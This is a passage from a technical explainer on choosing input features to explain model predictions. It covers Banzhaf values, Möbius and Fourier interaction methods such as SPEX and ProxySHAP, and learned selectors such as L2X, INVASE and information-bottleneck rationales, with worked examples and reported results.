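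Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested how often the top k features by each score matched the k features that determined the labels. They used four synthetic datasets and two kinds of model, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and also measured how similar the selections were across resamples. On their stability scale, values above 0.75 count as excellent.

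The amount of data made a large difference. In the table, "examples per feature" means the number of examples in the smaller class divided by the number of features. Greedy and optimal selection search directly for the best subset. "SHAP" here means ranking features by their average absolute score.

| Model | Examples per feature | Shapley effects | SAGE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Greedy 0.88, optimal 0.77 |
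| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Greedy 0.67, optimal 0.94 |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | SHAP 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | SHAP 0.69 |

Stable selections were not always correct. With five examples per feature, greedy selection for logistic regression had a stability of 0.88, but no method found the right features consistently. With 18 examples per feature, optimal selection found them most often, followed by SAGE and then Shapley effects. For XGBoost, the methods almost never found the right set with 100 examples per feature. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects found it most of the time, while SHAP rarely did. SAGE had also done better than SHAP at selection in earlier simulations by Fryer and colleagues.

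These results are encouraging for the two global scores, but the conditions were favourable. Wallsberger and colleagues told each method how many features to select, which a user would not normally know, and they did not vary the correlation between features, which causes many of the failures above. They also tested no neural networks. With XGBoost and 200 examples per feature, the model separated the classes almost perfectly whichever method chose the features, including SHAP, so a wrong selection could not have been detected from high accuracy.

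## What do Banzhaf values and interaction scores add?

The Shapley value is one of several ways to summarise a game with one number per feature. Others average the same marginal contributions with different weights, and some also score groups of features. Group scores matter more for selection, because a list of single scores cannot show that two features are copies of each other or that one is useful only with the other.

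### Banzhaf values

John Banzhaf proposed his value in the 1960s, in a law review article on weighted voting. For feature i, it is the plain average of the marginal contributions to all subsets of the other features:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d − 1)) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Shapley's formula gives every subset size the same total weight, while Banzhaf's gives every subset the same weight. Most subsets contain about half the features, so Banzhaf values depend mainly on subsets of about that size. With 49 image patches, subsets containing 17 to 31 of the other patches carry about 97% of the weight in a Banzhaf value and 31% in a Shapley value.

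In the three-bit example, bit a adds 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to the four subsets of the other bits, so its Banzhaf value, the average, is 0.3. The Banzhaf values of b and c are −0.1 and 0.2. All three equal the Shapley values, but Banzhaf and Shapley values usually differ in games where larger groups matter.

Banzhaf values give up the efficiency axiom, so they need not add up to the prediction minus the average output. Wang and Jia (2022) argue in *Data Banzhaf* that this matters little when a user needs only a ranking. They compare how well rankings hold up under noise in v for different semivalues, the scores that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency. Suppose that, at every subset size, adding player i raises v by at least τ more on average than adding player j. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to v that can reverse the order of two such players. They prove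 that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. With 20 players, it tolerates a typical error of 0.5τ in each value of v, compared with about 0.013τ for the Shapley value.

This guarantee concerns the worst possible noise, but they found that Banzhaf rankings were also much more stable than Shapley rankings under ordinary noise. They scored training images by how much each improved a neural network's accuracy, then repeated the calculation with different random seeds. For a sample of 20 images, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values. Despite this stability, Banzhaf values were the best of seven scores at detecting mislabelled examples on only six of 13 datasets.

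The noise in those experiments came from retraining a network for every subset. The advantage is probably smaller when explaining one prediction, because this requires no retraining and a trained network normally gives the same output for the same masked input. For models made of decision trees, *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) found that Shapley and Banzhaf values gave almost the same ranking of features, but Banzhaf values were faster to compute and had smaller numerical errors.

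For other models, *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) showed that the Banzhaf values are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression in which every mask has equal weight. Its estimator draws random masks, pairs each with its complement and fits the regression. On US census data, with 20 evaluations per feature, the estimator's median relative squared error was 0.0006. A simpler method, which averages v over the sampled subsets that contain a feature and subtracts the average over those that don't, had an error of 0.048.

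Banzhaf values do not solve the problem of copies. If three columns record the same income, each copy adds 0.3 only when neither of the other two is known, which happens in a quarter of the subsets. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 0.075, even lower than its Shapley value of 0.1, so the unrelated feature e, with 0.15, still ranks first.

### The Möbius transform

The Möbius transform keeps the information that single scores lose. It writes v(S) as a sum of effects, one for each group T of features inside S:

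v(S) = Σ m(T).

The effect of a group is what its members add together beyond the effects of all smaller groups within it. One can calculate it by adding and subtracting values of v:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T. For a and c, this gives 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. The effects in the three-bit example are the four simple games that explained its Shapley values earlier: 0.2 for a, −0.2 for b, and 0.2 each for {a, c} and {b, c}, on top of the 0.5 with nothing known.

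*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) illustrates the transform with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". In a sentiment classifier, "never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, but the pair had a strong positive one. Masking "never" removed the pair's effect and lowered the total score from 0.98 to −0.96. The Shapley value of "never" combines its negative and positive effects into one number.

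Both kinds of value are sums over the groups that contain feature i:

φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|,  βᵢ = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T| − 1).

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas both give each member of a pair half of the pair's effect, so they agree when no group larger than two has an effect. In a group of three, each member gets a third of the effect under Shapley's formula and a quarter under Banzhaf's. In a group of ten, the Banzhaf shares add up to only 2% of the effect.

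Negative effects are especially useful for selection because they indicate redundancy. In the income example, each copy has an effect of 0.3 and each pair of copies has an effect of −0.3, so two copies add 0.3, while one copy and e add 0.45. A program given these effects can compare whole subsets. If it can keep only one feature, it will choose a copy, although e ranks first by both Shapley and Banzhaf values. If it can keep two, it will add e instead of a second copy.

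### Interaction indices

A full list of effects has 2^d entries. Interaction indices shorten it by scoring only groups of up to ℓ features, and they differ in how they handle the effects of larger groups.

The Shapley interaction index generalises the Shapley value to groups, but counts the same effect several times. In the three-bit example, its scores for single bits are the Shapley values, which already include the pairs' effects. It then counts those effects again in the scores for pairs, so the total is 0.8 instead of 0.4.

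The Shapley-Taylor index avoids this. It leaves the effects of groups with fewer than ℓ features unchanged, and divides each effect of a larger group equally among the groups of exactly ℓ features inside it. Faith-Shap instead fits a model to v with one coefficient for every group of up to ℓ features, using the same weights and the same two exact conditions as KernelSHAP. The fitted coefficients are its scores. Faith-Banzhaf fits the same kind of model with equal weights for all masks.

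With ℓ = 2, all three of these indices reproduce the effects in the three-bit example exactly. They differ on a game in which three features together add 1 and any smaller group adds nothing:

| Index (ℓ = 2) | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

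Shapley-Taylor correctly gives zero to each feature alone, but its scores predict 0.33 for every pair, when the true value is 0. Faith-Shap's prediction is closer, at 0.17, but it achieves this by giving negative scores to features that never lower v. Faith-Shap is therefore the better choice for predicting the network's output, and Shapley-Taylor for learning what a feature does alone.

### Recovering the effects from few network calls

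With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so even listing the candidates soon becomes impractical. A shortcut exists if the transform is sparse, meaning that few groups have a noticeable effect. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues tested for sparsity in a breast cancer model and two language models. With about 20 features, they could compute all of the roughly one million effects. A few thousand were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important groups were small. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models were relatively large.

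The algorithm of Kang and colleagues, the sparse Möbius transform, finds the important effects without checking every group. It works as follows:

1. **Sort the effects into bins.** Vary only a few features and keep all the others. The Möbius transform of the resulting outputs gives a short list of totals, each of which is the sum of many effects.
2. **Identify effects that are alone in a bin.** Repeat the queries with another feature removed. If a bin's total drops to zero, its only effect involves that feature. If the total stays the same, the effect does not involve it. Any other change means that the bin holds more than one effect.
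3. **Subtract what is known.** Sort the effects into different bins by varying other features, and subtract every effect already found. A bin that held two effects may now hold one, which the program can identify in turn.

In the three-bit example, suppose the program varies a and c:

| Bin | Total with b kept | Total with b removed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a nor c | 0.3 | 0.5 | More than one effect |
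| a only | 0.2 | 0.2 | {a} has effect 0.2 |
| c only | 0.2 | 0 | {b, c} has effect 0.2 |
| a and c | 0.2 | 0.2 | {a, c} has effect 0.2 |

Varying b instead puts the effects of b and {b, c}, −0.2 and 0.2, in the same bin, where they sum to 0. Subtracting the known 0.2 for {b, c} from this sum gives −0.2 for b. This example uses all eight values of v, so it saves no evaluations, but the savings grow quickly with the number of features.

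For K non-zero effects among n features, the number of queries grows in proportion to Kn. If no group has more than t members, the number grows only in proportion to Kt log n, because the program can remove many features at once. Kang and colleagues took this idea from group testing, which Robert Dorfman devised in the 1940s to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling blood samples. In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 effects, about 100,000 queries were enough to recover the effects perfectly.

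The guarantees assume that the important groups are scattered at random. In real text, these groups tend to overlap, since words that matter as a pair often also belong to an important group of three.

### SPEX

Small effects that the algorithm treats as zero act as noise, and the Möbius transform amplifies it. The effect of a five-feature group is a sum of 32 values of v with plus or minus signs, so independent errors in those values produce an error nearly six times as large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice for this reason. They use the Fourier transform instead:

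v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T).

Each coefficient F(T) is an average over all masks, with a minus sign for masks that keep an odd number of the features in T, so errors tend to cancel. The Banzhaf value of feature i is −2F({i}), and simple formulas convert the coefficients into Shapley values and the interaction indices.

SPEX also sorts coefficients into bins. To identify a group T, it chooses a set of features and, in every mask, removes those that were kept and keeps those that were removed. This flips the sign of F(T) if the chosen set contains an odd number of T's members. The pattern of flips over many chosen sets identifies T, but other coefficients in the bin corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore chooses the sets according to an error-correcting code, as used in digital communications, which can recover T despite a few wrong signs.

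In the main experiments, SPEX made 21,504 calls for inputs with 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for those with about 1,000 to 2,000. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 10,000 new random masks per input, using R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the explanation predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. The tasks were judging film reviews, answering questions about a paragraph that require arithmetic or counting (DROP), and answering questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

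| Task and unit | Features | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, words | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, words | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

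On short inputs, indices that list every group do about as well as SPEX. For HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with pairs scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57.

SHAP scores very low partly because of how the test works. The test uses random masks that keep about half the features. Banzhaf values give the best additive fit to such masks, while a Shapley fit must match the outputs for the full and the empty input. In the three-bit example, the two methods give identical feature scores, but the Banzhaf fit starts from 0.4 instead of 0.5, and its R² is 0.875, compared with 0.625 for the Shapley fit. The test also measures behaviour on text with half its words missing, which few users need to explain.

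A case study by Kang and colleagues shows what group scores can reveal. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people, which makes pulling the lever pointless. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

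### Fitting trees to the network's outputs

Calling a large model tens of thousands of times per explanation takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold by using the overlap between groups. For film reviews and captioned images, removing one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients left a smaller group that also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

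Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, are good at learning such hierarchies. ProxySPEX queries the network on random masks, fits the trees to its outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. For a 300-word text, ProxySPEX was tested with about 5,000 to 20,000 queries. Across four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 features, its explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a lasso regression on single features.

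ProxySPEX can also select features directly. Its sparse formula lets a standard integer-programming solver find the r features whose joint removal should change the output most. Butler and colleagues found that removing these features changed the model's actual output over 20% more than removing the lasso's top features. The method works less well when large groups matter but the smaller groups inside them do not, because the trees then have no simple effects to build on.

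*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a faster way to compute interaction scores from trees. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take time that grows exponentially with the depth of a tree, while ProxySHAP needs only one pass over the tree's leaves for each group of features. It can also estimate scores for whatever the trees failed to learn and add them as a correction. On 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for interactions, and it handled more than 1,000 features. Many of the tabular models in the comparison were boosted trees, which favours ProxySHAP, but it was also more accurate on neural networks.

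The correction does not always help, because its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1) divided by the number of calls, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k − 1). With 100 features and groups of up to three, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 calls.

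### Images and video

Interactions can link parts of an image to one another or to words. When a vision-language model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball", SHAP gave high scores to the patches showing the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between parts of the dog, which are partly redundant. Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, using 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations for the same computing time than ProxySPEX or the regression method designed for this task. The correction made it about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

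Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, estimated Shapley values for six models answering multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a feature, with up to 180 frames per video and 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. When they added up the absolute scores of the frames, the question and the answer options, the video contributed less than a third of the total for every model except VideoLLaMA3. Individual frames also scored far lower than individual words, especially in models that take many frames. Adding more answer options increased the video's share.

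The low scores of single frames are weak evidence that models make little use of video. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so they split the credit, as the three income columns do. A user who kept only the highest-scoring features could therefore discard almost all the frames even when the video is essential. The video's low total share is better evidence, because splitting credit among copies does not reduce their combined score.

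## How can a network learn to select the most informative features?

Shapley and Banzhaf values give every feature a score, which someone then has to turn into a subset. A selector maps an input directly to a mask. Training one takes many examples, but it can then explain a new input in a single pass.

There is no collection of correct masks to train a selector on, so researchers pair the selector with a predictor, a second network that receives only the selected features. They count a mask as good if the predictor predicts well with it.

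### Rationales for text

This approach began with text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector to pick out a rationale, meaning a few words that are enough to predict the label. One beer review in their data gave five stars for appearance, and the rationale was the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". (They call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder".)

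The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. A program then draws a random mask z from these probabilities, and the predictor estimates the ratings y from the kept words. The cost of a mask is

‖prediction − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|,

where z_t is the mask's digit for word t. The λ₁ term penalises every kept word. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The masks 01100 and 01010 both keep two words, but the first has two switches and the second has four.

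Training runs into a problem at the random draw. A network learns from the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the cost, and a digit that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues get around this with the identity

∇ E[cost] = E[ cost · ∇ log p(z | x) ],

where p(z | x) is the probability that the selector gives to mask z. The program draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and lowers the probability of the expensive ones more than that of the cheap ones. This technique, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning. It needs only the cost of each mask, so it works with any predictor.

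The beer reviews came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had also marked the sentences about each aspect in 994 of the reviews, so Lei and colleagues could check whether the selected words came from the right sentences. The table gives the percentage that did. For each aspect, all the methods selected about the same share of the text, 13–14% for appearance and 7% for the other two.

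| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Network with attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each word chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, each choice depending on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These results depended on how the data were prepared. A beer that gets a high rating for appearance usually gets one for smell too (the correlation between pairs of ratings averaged 63.5%), so words about smell help to predict the rating for appearance. To keep the selector from using such words, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

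A second test involved finding similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Searching with the full text of a question gave a mean average precision of 53.0 on the test set, where 100 would mean that every similar question ranked above every dissimilar one. A rationale with about 12% of the words gave 54.6, and one with about 33% gave 55.6. Searching with only the question's title, which a person had written as a summary, gave 60.0.

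A rationale of this kind explains the predictor trained with it, but not a network already trained on full texts, which may base its predictions on other words.

Training the two networks together is also difficult. If the selector picks poor words at first, the predictor learns from them and gives the selector misleading feedback. In the beer experiments, the first few rounds of training produced bad rationales. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes later work that trains the selector and the predictor separately for this reason. Other researchers kept joint training but replaced REINFORCE. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that Bastings and colleagues got better results in 2019 by drawing masks in a way that gradients can pass through.

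### L2X

The L2X selector of Chen and colleagues explains an existing network. Training requires a set of inputs and the network's output probabilities for them, but no true labels. The user chooses the number of features, k, and the aim is to

maximise I(X_S; Y), where S is the selector's choice for input X and |S| = k.

Here Y is a label drawn from the network's output probabilities. The mutual information equals

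I(X_S; Y) = E[ log p(Y | X_S) ] + H(Y),

and the entropy H(Y) is the same whatever the selector does, so only the first term matters. However, p(Y | X_S) is unknown, and there is a different one for every subset. For ten words in a text of 400, there are more than 10^19 subsets.

L2X replaces the unknown distribution with the output q of a predictor. For any q at all,

E[ log p(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log q(Y | X_S) ],

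because predicting with the wrong probabilities can only increase the average surprise. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound, and the gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between p and q. In the three-bit example, if only a = 1 is known, the correct probability that the label is 1 is 0.7. A predictor that outputs 0.7 scores −0.881 bits on average, and one that outputs 0.6 scores −0.912. Improving the predictor therefore tightens the bound, while improving the selector raises the quantity being bounded, so L2X trains both to maximise the same expression. A single predictor covers all the subsets by reading the input with the unselected features set to zero.

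That leaves the random draw of the subset. Instead of REINFORCE, Chen and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which earlier work had found to give less noisy gradients. Suppose the selector gives feature i the probability pᵢ. To draw one feature, a program takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature, converts it to Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and picks the feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ. This picks each feature with exactly its probability pᵢ, but "pick the largest" has no useful gradient either. The trick is to soften it:

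Cᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ].

The numbers Cᵢ add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, the largest is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.1.

For example, suppose the selector gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The softened draw is (0.012, 0.000, 0.988), which is nearly the same as picking c. At τ = 1, it would be (0.37, 0.06, 0.57), which is too evenly spread to count as a selection.

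To select k features, L2X makes k independent draws and takes the largest value for each feature:

Vᵢ = max(Cᵢ¹, …, Cᵢᵏ).

If a second draw gives (0.999, 0.000, 0.001), the result is V = (0.999, 0.000, 0.988), a soft mask that keeps a and c. The mask keeps fewer than k features when draws select the same feature. With these probabilities, two draws do so 46% of the time.

Multiplying the input by V gives the predictor something close to a masked input, and gradients now pass from the predictor back into the selector. Write g for the predictor's output. The final objective is to maximise

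E[ Σ_y p(y | x) log g(V ⊙ x, y) ],

where ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in V. After training, L2X no longer needs the random draws or the predictor. It runs the selector once on a new input and keeps the k features with the highest weights.

### What the best selector would choose

The objective is an average over all inputs, while an explanation concerns one of them. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues connects the two. It states that the best possible selector chooses, for each input x, the subset S that minimises

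E[ −log p(Y | x_S) | x ],

which is the cross-entropy between the network's output for the full input and its expected output given only x_S. Conversely, any selector that maximises the objective makes this choice for almost every input. The proof uses the fact that a selector can treat each input separately, so the average is highest when every term in it is. A real selector may fall short because it has limited capacity and training data.

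For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 with k = 1, the cross-entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.44 for a, 1.12 for b and 0.69 for c, so a is the best single bit.

For other inputs, the best single bit is always the one that c points to, although the other is equally good when a and b are equal. Choosing one bit for each input in this way gives an average cross-entropy of 0.44, which is better than the 0.51 achieved by the best pair of bits fixed for the whole dataset.

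The single-bit explanation leaves out the switch feature c, which the selector needs to choose between a and b. With k = 2, the best subset is {a, c}. The theorem also assumes that the predictor outputs 0.7 when it receives only a = 1, but a predictor that receives a only when c = 1 can learn to output 0.9. This is an example of encoding, in which the choice of features itself conveys information.

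### How well L2X worked

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic datasets with ten features, where they knew which features determined the label. In one, the label depends on the product of two features, so neither is informative alone, as with bit c. In another, a switch feature determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. They trained a network on each dataset and compared how highly six methods ranked the right features. L2X did best on the switch data and on a dataset with four separate non-linear effects. It tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT on the product data, and every method was nearly perfect on the remaining dataset. L2X had an advantage because its k matched the true number of features.

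Once trained, it was also the fastest method at explaining 10,000 inputs. Even with its training time included, it was much faster than LIME or SHAP.

The high agreement on real data, 90.8% with ten words of a film review and 95.8% with four patches of a digit, came from running the original network rather than the predictor trained alongside L2X's selector. That predictor might do well with features that have little effect on the original network's output.

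The 84.4% agreement between the network and people who read only the ten words is somewhat inflated, since it excludes reviews that the readers judged neutral, often because the selected words expressed no opinion. The 83.3% figure for people who read whole reviews comes from a different study, so the small difference is not evidence that ten words are clearer than the full text.

When L2X selected one sentence per review instead, the network's classification stayed the same 84.4% of the time according to the paper's text, or 84.9% according to a table. The 84.4% may be a copying error, since it is also the figure for people who read ten words. People who read the single sentence agreed with the network 77.4% of the time.

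### Letting the number of features vary

One input may need more features than another. A short, angry review might need one word, while a mixed review might need a dozen. L2X uses the same k for both. INVASE, the method of Yoon and colleagues, replaces the fixed k with a price λ for each selected feature and minimises

E[ D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ) + λ|S| ],

where D is the KL divergence and S is again the selector's choice for x.

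INVASE can select any number of features because it makes a separate yes-or-no draw for each one. It also returns to the approach of Lei and colleagues, in which gradients do not pass through the mask. The penalty can therefore count the selected features exactly, although a count has no gradient. The method uses three networks: the selector, a predictor that sees the selected features, and a baseline network that sees all of them. Each training step works as follows:

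1. Run the selector on an input x to get a probability for every feature, and draw a random mask s from these probabilities.
2. Run the predictor on the masked input and the baseline network on the full input. Subtract the baseline network's cross-entropy loss from the predictor's.
3. Add λ for each selected feature. The total is the cost of the mask.
4. Adjust the selector using the cost multiplied by ∇ log π(s | x), where π(s | x) is the probability it gave to the mask.
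5. Adjust the predictor and the baseline network to predict the label better.

This is an actor-critic method, a type of reinforcement learning in which one network chooses an action and another evaluates the result. Suppose the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the label is 1 and the penalty λ is 0.1 bits for each feature kept. A mask that keeps only a gives a predicted probability of 0.7, compared with the baseline network's 0.9, so its loss is 0.363 + 0.1 = 0.463 bits. A mask that keeps a and c matches the baseline's prediction, so its loss is only the 0.2-bit penalty. Training therefore makes the selector more likely to keep a and c.

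The baseline network makes this learning steadier. Some labels are hard to predict even from the full input, and without a baseline, the resulting high loss would penalise the selected mask even when the mask was not the cause. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that removing the baseline would not change what the method minimises, because the baseline's loss is the same for every mask.

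According to Covert and colleagues, INVASE trains on the true labels, so its selections explain the data. To explain an existing network, a user would replace the labels with that network's outputs.

Yoon and colleagues compared INVASE with L2X on synthetic data with 11 features, one of them a switch. Three features were relevant for about half the inputs, and five for the rest. In the table, "found" is the percentage of relevant features that the method selected, and "wrong" is the percentage of its selections that were irrelevant.

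| Method | 3 relevant: found | 3 relevant: wrong | 5 relevant: found | 5 relevant: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 99.5 | 24.6 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| L2X, k = 3 | 71.1 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 4.6 |
| L2X, k = 4 | 81.0 | 39.2 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| L2X, k = 5 | 89.9 | 46.0 | 84.6 | 15.4 |

No fixed k can be right for both groups. With k = 5, at least 40% of the features L2X selects in the first group must be irrelevant, and with k = 3, it can find at most 60% of the relevant features in the second. INVASE adapted the number of features it selected to each group, though it selected about four where only three were relevant.

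Adding 89 irrelevant features made the task much harder. Over both groups, INVASE then found 66.3% of the relevant features, and 40.5% of its selections were wrong. L2X with k = 4 found 48.5% of the relevant features, and 46.4% of its selections were wrong. On data with 100 features where the label depends only on the product of two, L2X found 6.1% of the relevant features and INVASE found all of them.

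On another dataset, where the two groups shared no relevant features except the switch, INVASE almost never selected the switch for one of the groups. The selector could use the switch to choose which features to keep without passing the switch to the predictor, which is another case of encoding.

On real data, Yoon and colleagues could test only how well the selected features predict. They used records of 40,409 patients with heart failure and measured the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died within three years than to one who survived. This probability was 0.722 with INVASE's selections, 0.720 with all 31 features and 0.609 with L2X's selections. INVASE evidently kept the useful information, but it selected over 40% of the features on average, or about 13 per patient, which is a long list for an explanation.

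### Information bottlenecks

Counting features is a crude measure of how much an explanation contains. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, compare two explanations of a film review, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking". Both would count as equally sparse, but the first repeats itself. Their method, VIBI, therefore uses the information bottleneck principle, which favours a summary that is informative about the output while keeping as little information as possible about the input. If t is the masked input, VIBI maximises

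I(t; y) − β I(x; t),

where β sets the price of each bit of information kept about the input.

Neither term can be computed directly. For the first, VIBI uses the same lower bound as L2X, with a predictor q. For the second, it bounds the information in the masked input by the information in the mask z, plus a constant. The result is

E[ log q(y | t) ] − β E[ D( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) ) ],

where p(z | x) is the selector's distribution over masks and r(z) is a fixed distribution, called the prior, that does not depend on the input. Bang and colleagues draw the masks with Gumbel-softmax and still select a fixed number of features, k, for every input.

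The second bound loses much of the original idea. It depends only on which positions the mask keeps, so with a prior that treats all positions alike, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking" can have the same penalty. It also discourages local selection. In the three-bit example, keeping c along with a when c = 1, or with b when c = 0, provides 0.531 bits about the label, compared with 0.266 for a fixed pair. But the mask then reveals c, which is one bit of information about the input, while a fixed mask reveals nothing. Even with the most favourable prior, the local rule scores higher than a fixed pair only if β is below 0.266.

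Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, note a similar weakness. A mask that keeps everything is independent of the input, so the penalty on its own does not guarantee a short explanation. They use the prior to control the length instead. Under their prior, each sentence of a text has the same probability π of being kept, such as 0.2, and the loss to minimise is

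E[ −log q(y | m ⊙ x) ] + β Σⱼ D( p(mⱼ | x) ‖ π ),

where mⱼ is the mask's digit for sentence j, and D compares the selector's probability of keeping it with π.

An ordinary length penalty is lowest when the selector keeps nothing. With π = 0.2, the new penalty is zero when the probability of keeping a sentence is 0.2, and rises to 0.32 bits if the selector is certain to drop the sentence and 2.32 bits if it is certain to keep it. The penalty therefore encourages the selector to give some sentences a chance of being kept while it learns which ones matter.

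Paranjape and colleagues call this method Sparse IB and built it from two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. They compared it with a length penalty that applies only above the target length. In the table, "score" is the task's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. "Agreement" is the F1 overlap between the selected words and those that people marked as evidence.

| Task | Full text: score | Length penalty: score | Sparse IB: score | Length penalty: agreement | Sparse IB: agreement |
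|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Results of medical trials | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

Sparse IB did better on every task, usually by a small margin, but it always scored lower than a model that read the full text. Agreement with people's choices was low throughout, so a selector can learn to pick sentences that support fairly accurate predictions but that readers would not choose.

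Human examples helped much more than the choice of penalty. When Paranjape and colleagues trained the selector with evidence marked in a quarter of the training texts, agreement on the fact-checking task rose from 42.7 to 63.9. The score rose to 88.8, close to the 89.5 for full texts. The gains on film reviews were small.

At test time, Sparse IB keeps the top π share of the sentences in each text, so the number it keeps depends only on the text's length. Of the selectors described here, INVASE and the rationale selector of Lei and colleagues adjust the number of features they select to the content of the input.

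### Selecting by causal influence

All of these methods look for features that are informative about the output. In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) object that a feature can be informative without influencing the network. For example, the network ignores the fourth bit d, but d always equals a. The two bits therefore have the same mutual information with the label, so L2X's criterion does not favor a over d.

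They propose selecting the k features with the greatest causal strength, a measure based on cutting the connections from some inputs to the output and observing how much the output's distribution changes. If the features do not influence one another, the causal strength of a subset S is

I(X_S; Y | X_R) = H(Y | X_R) − H(Y | X),

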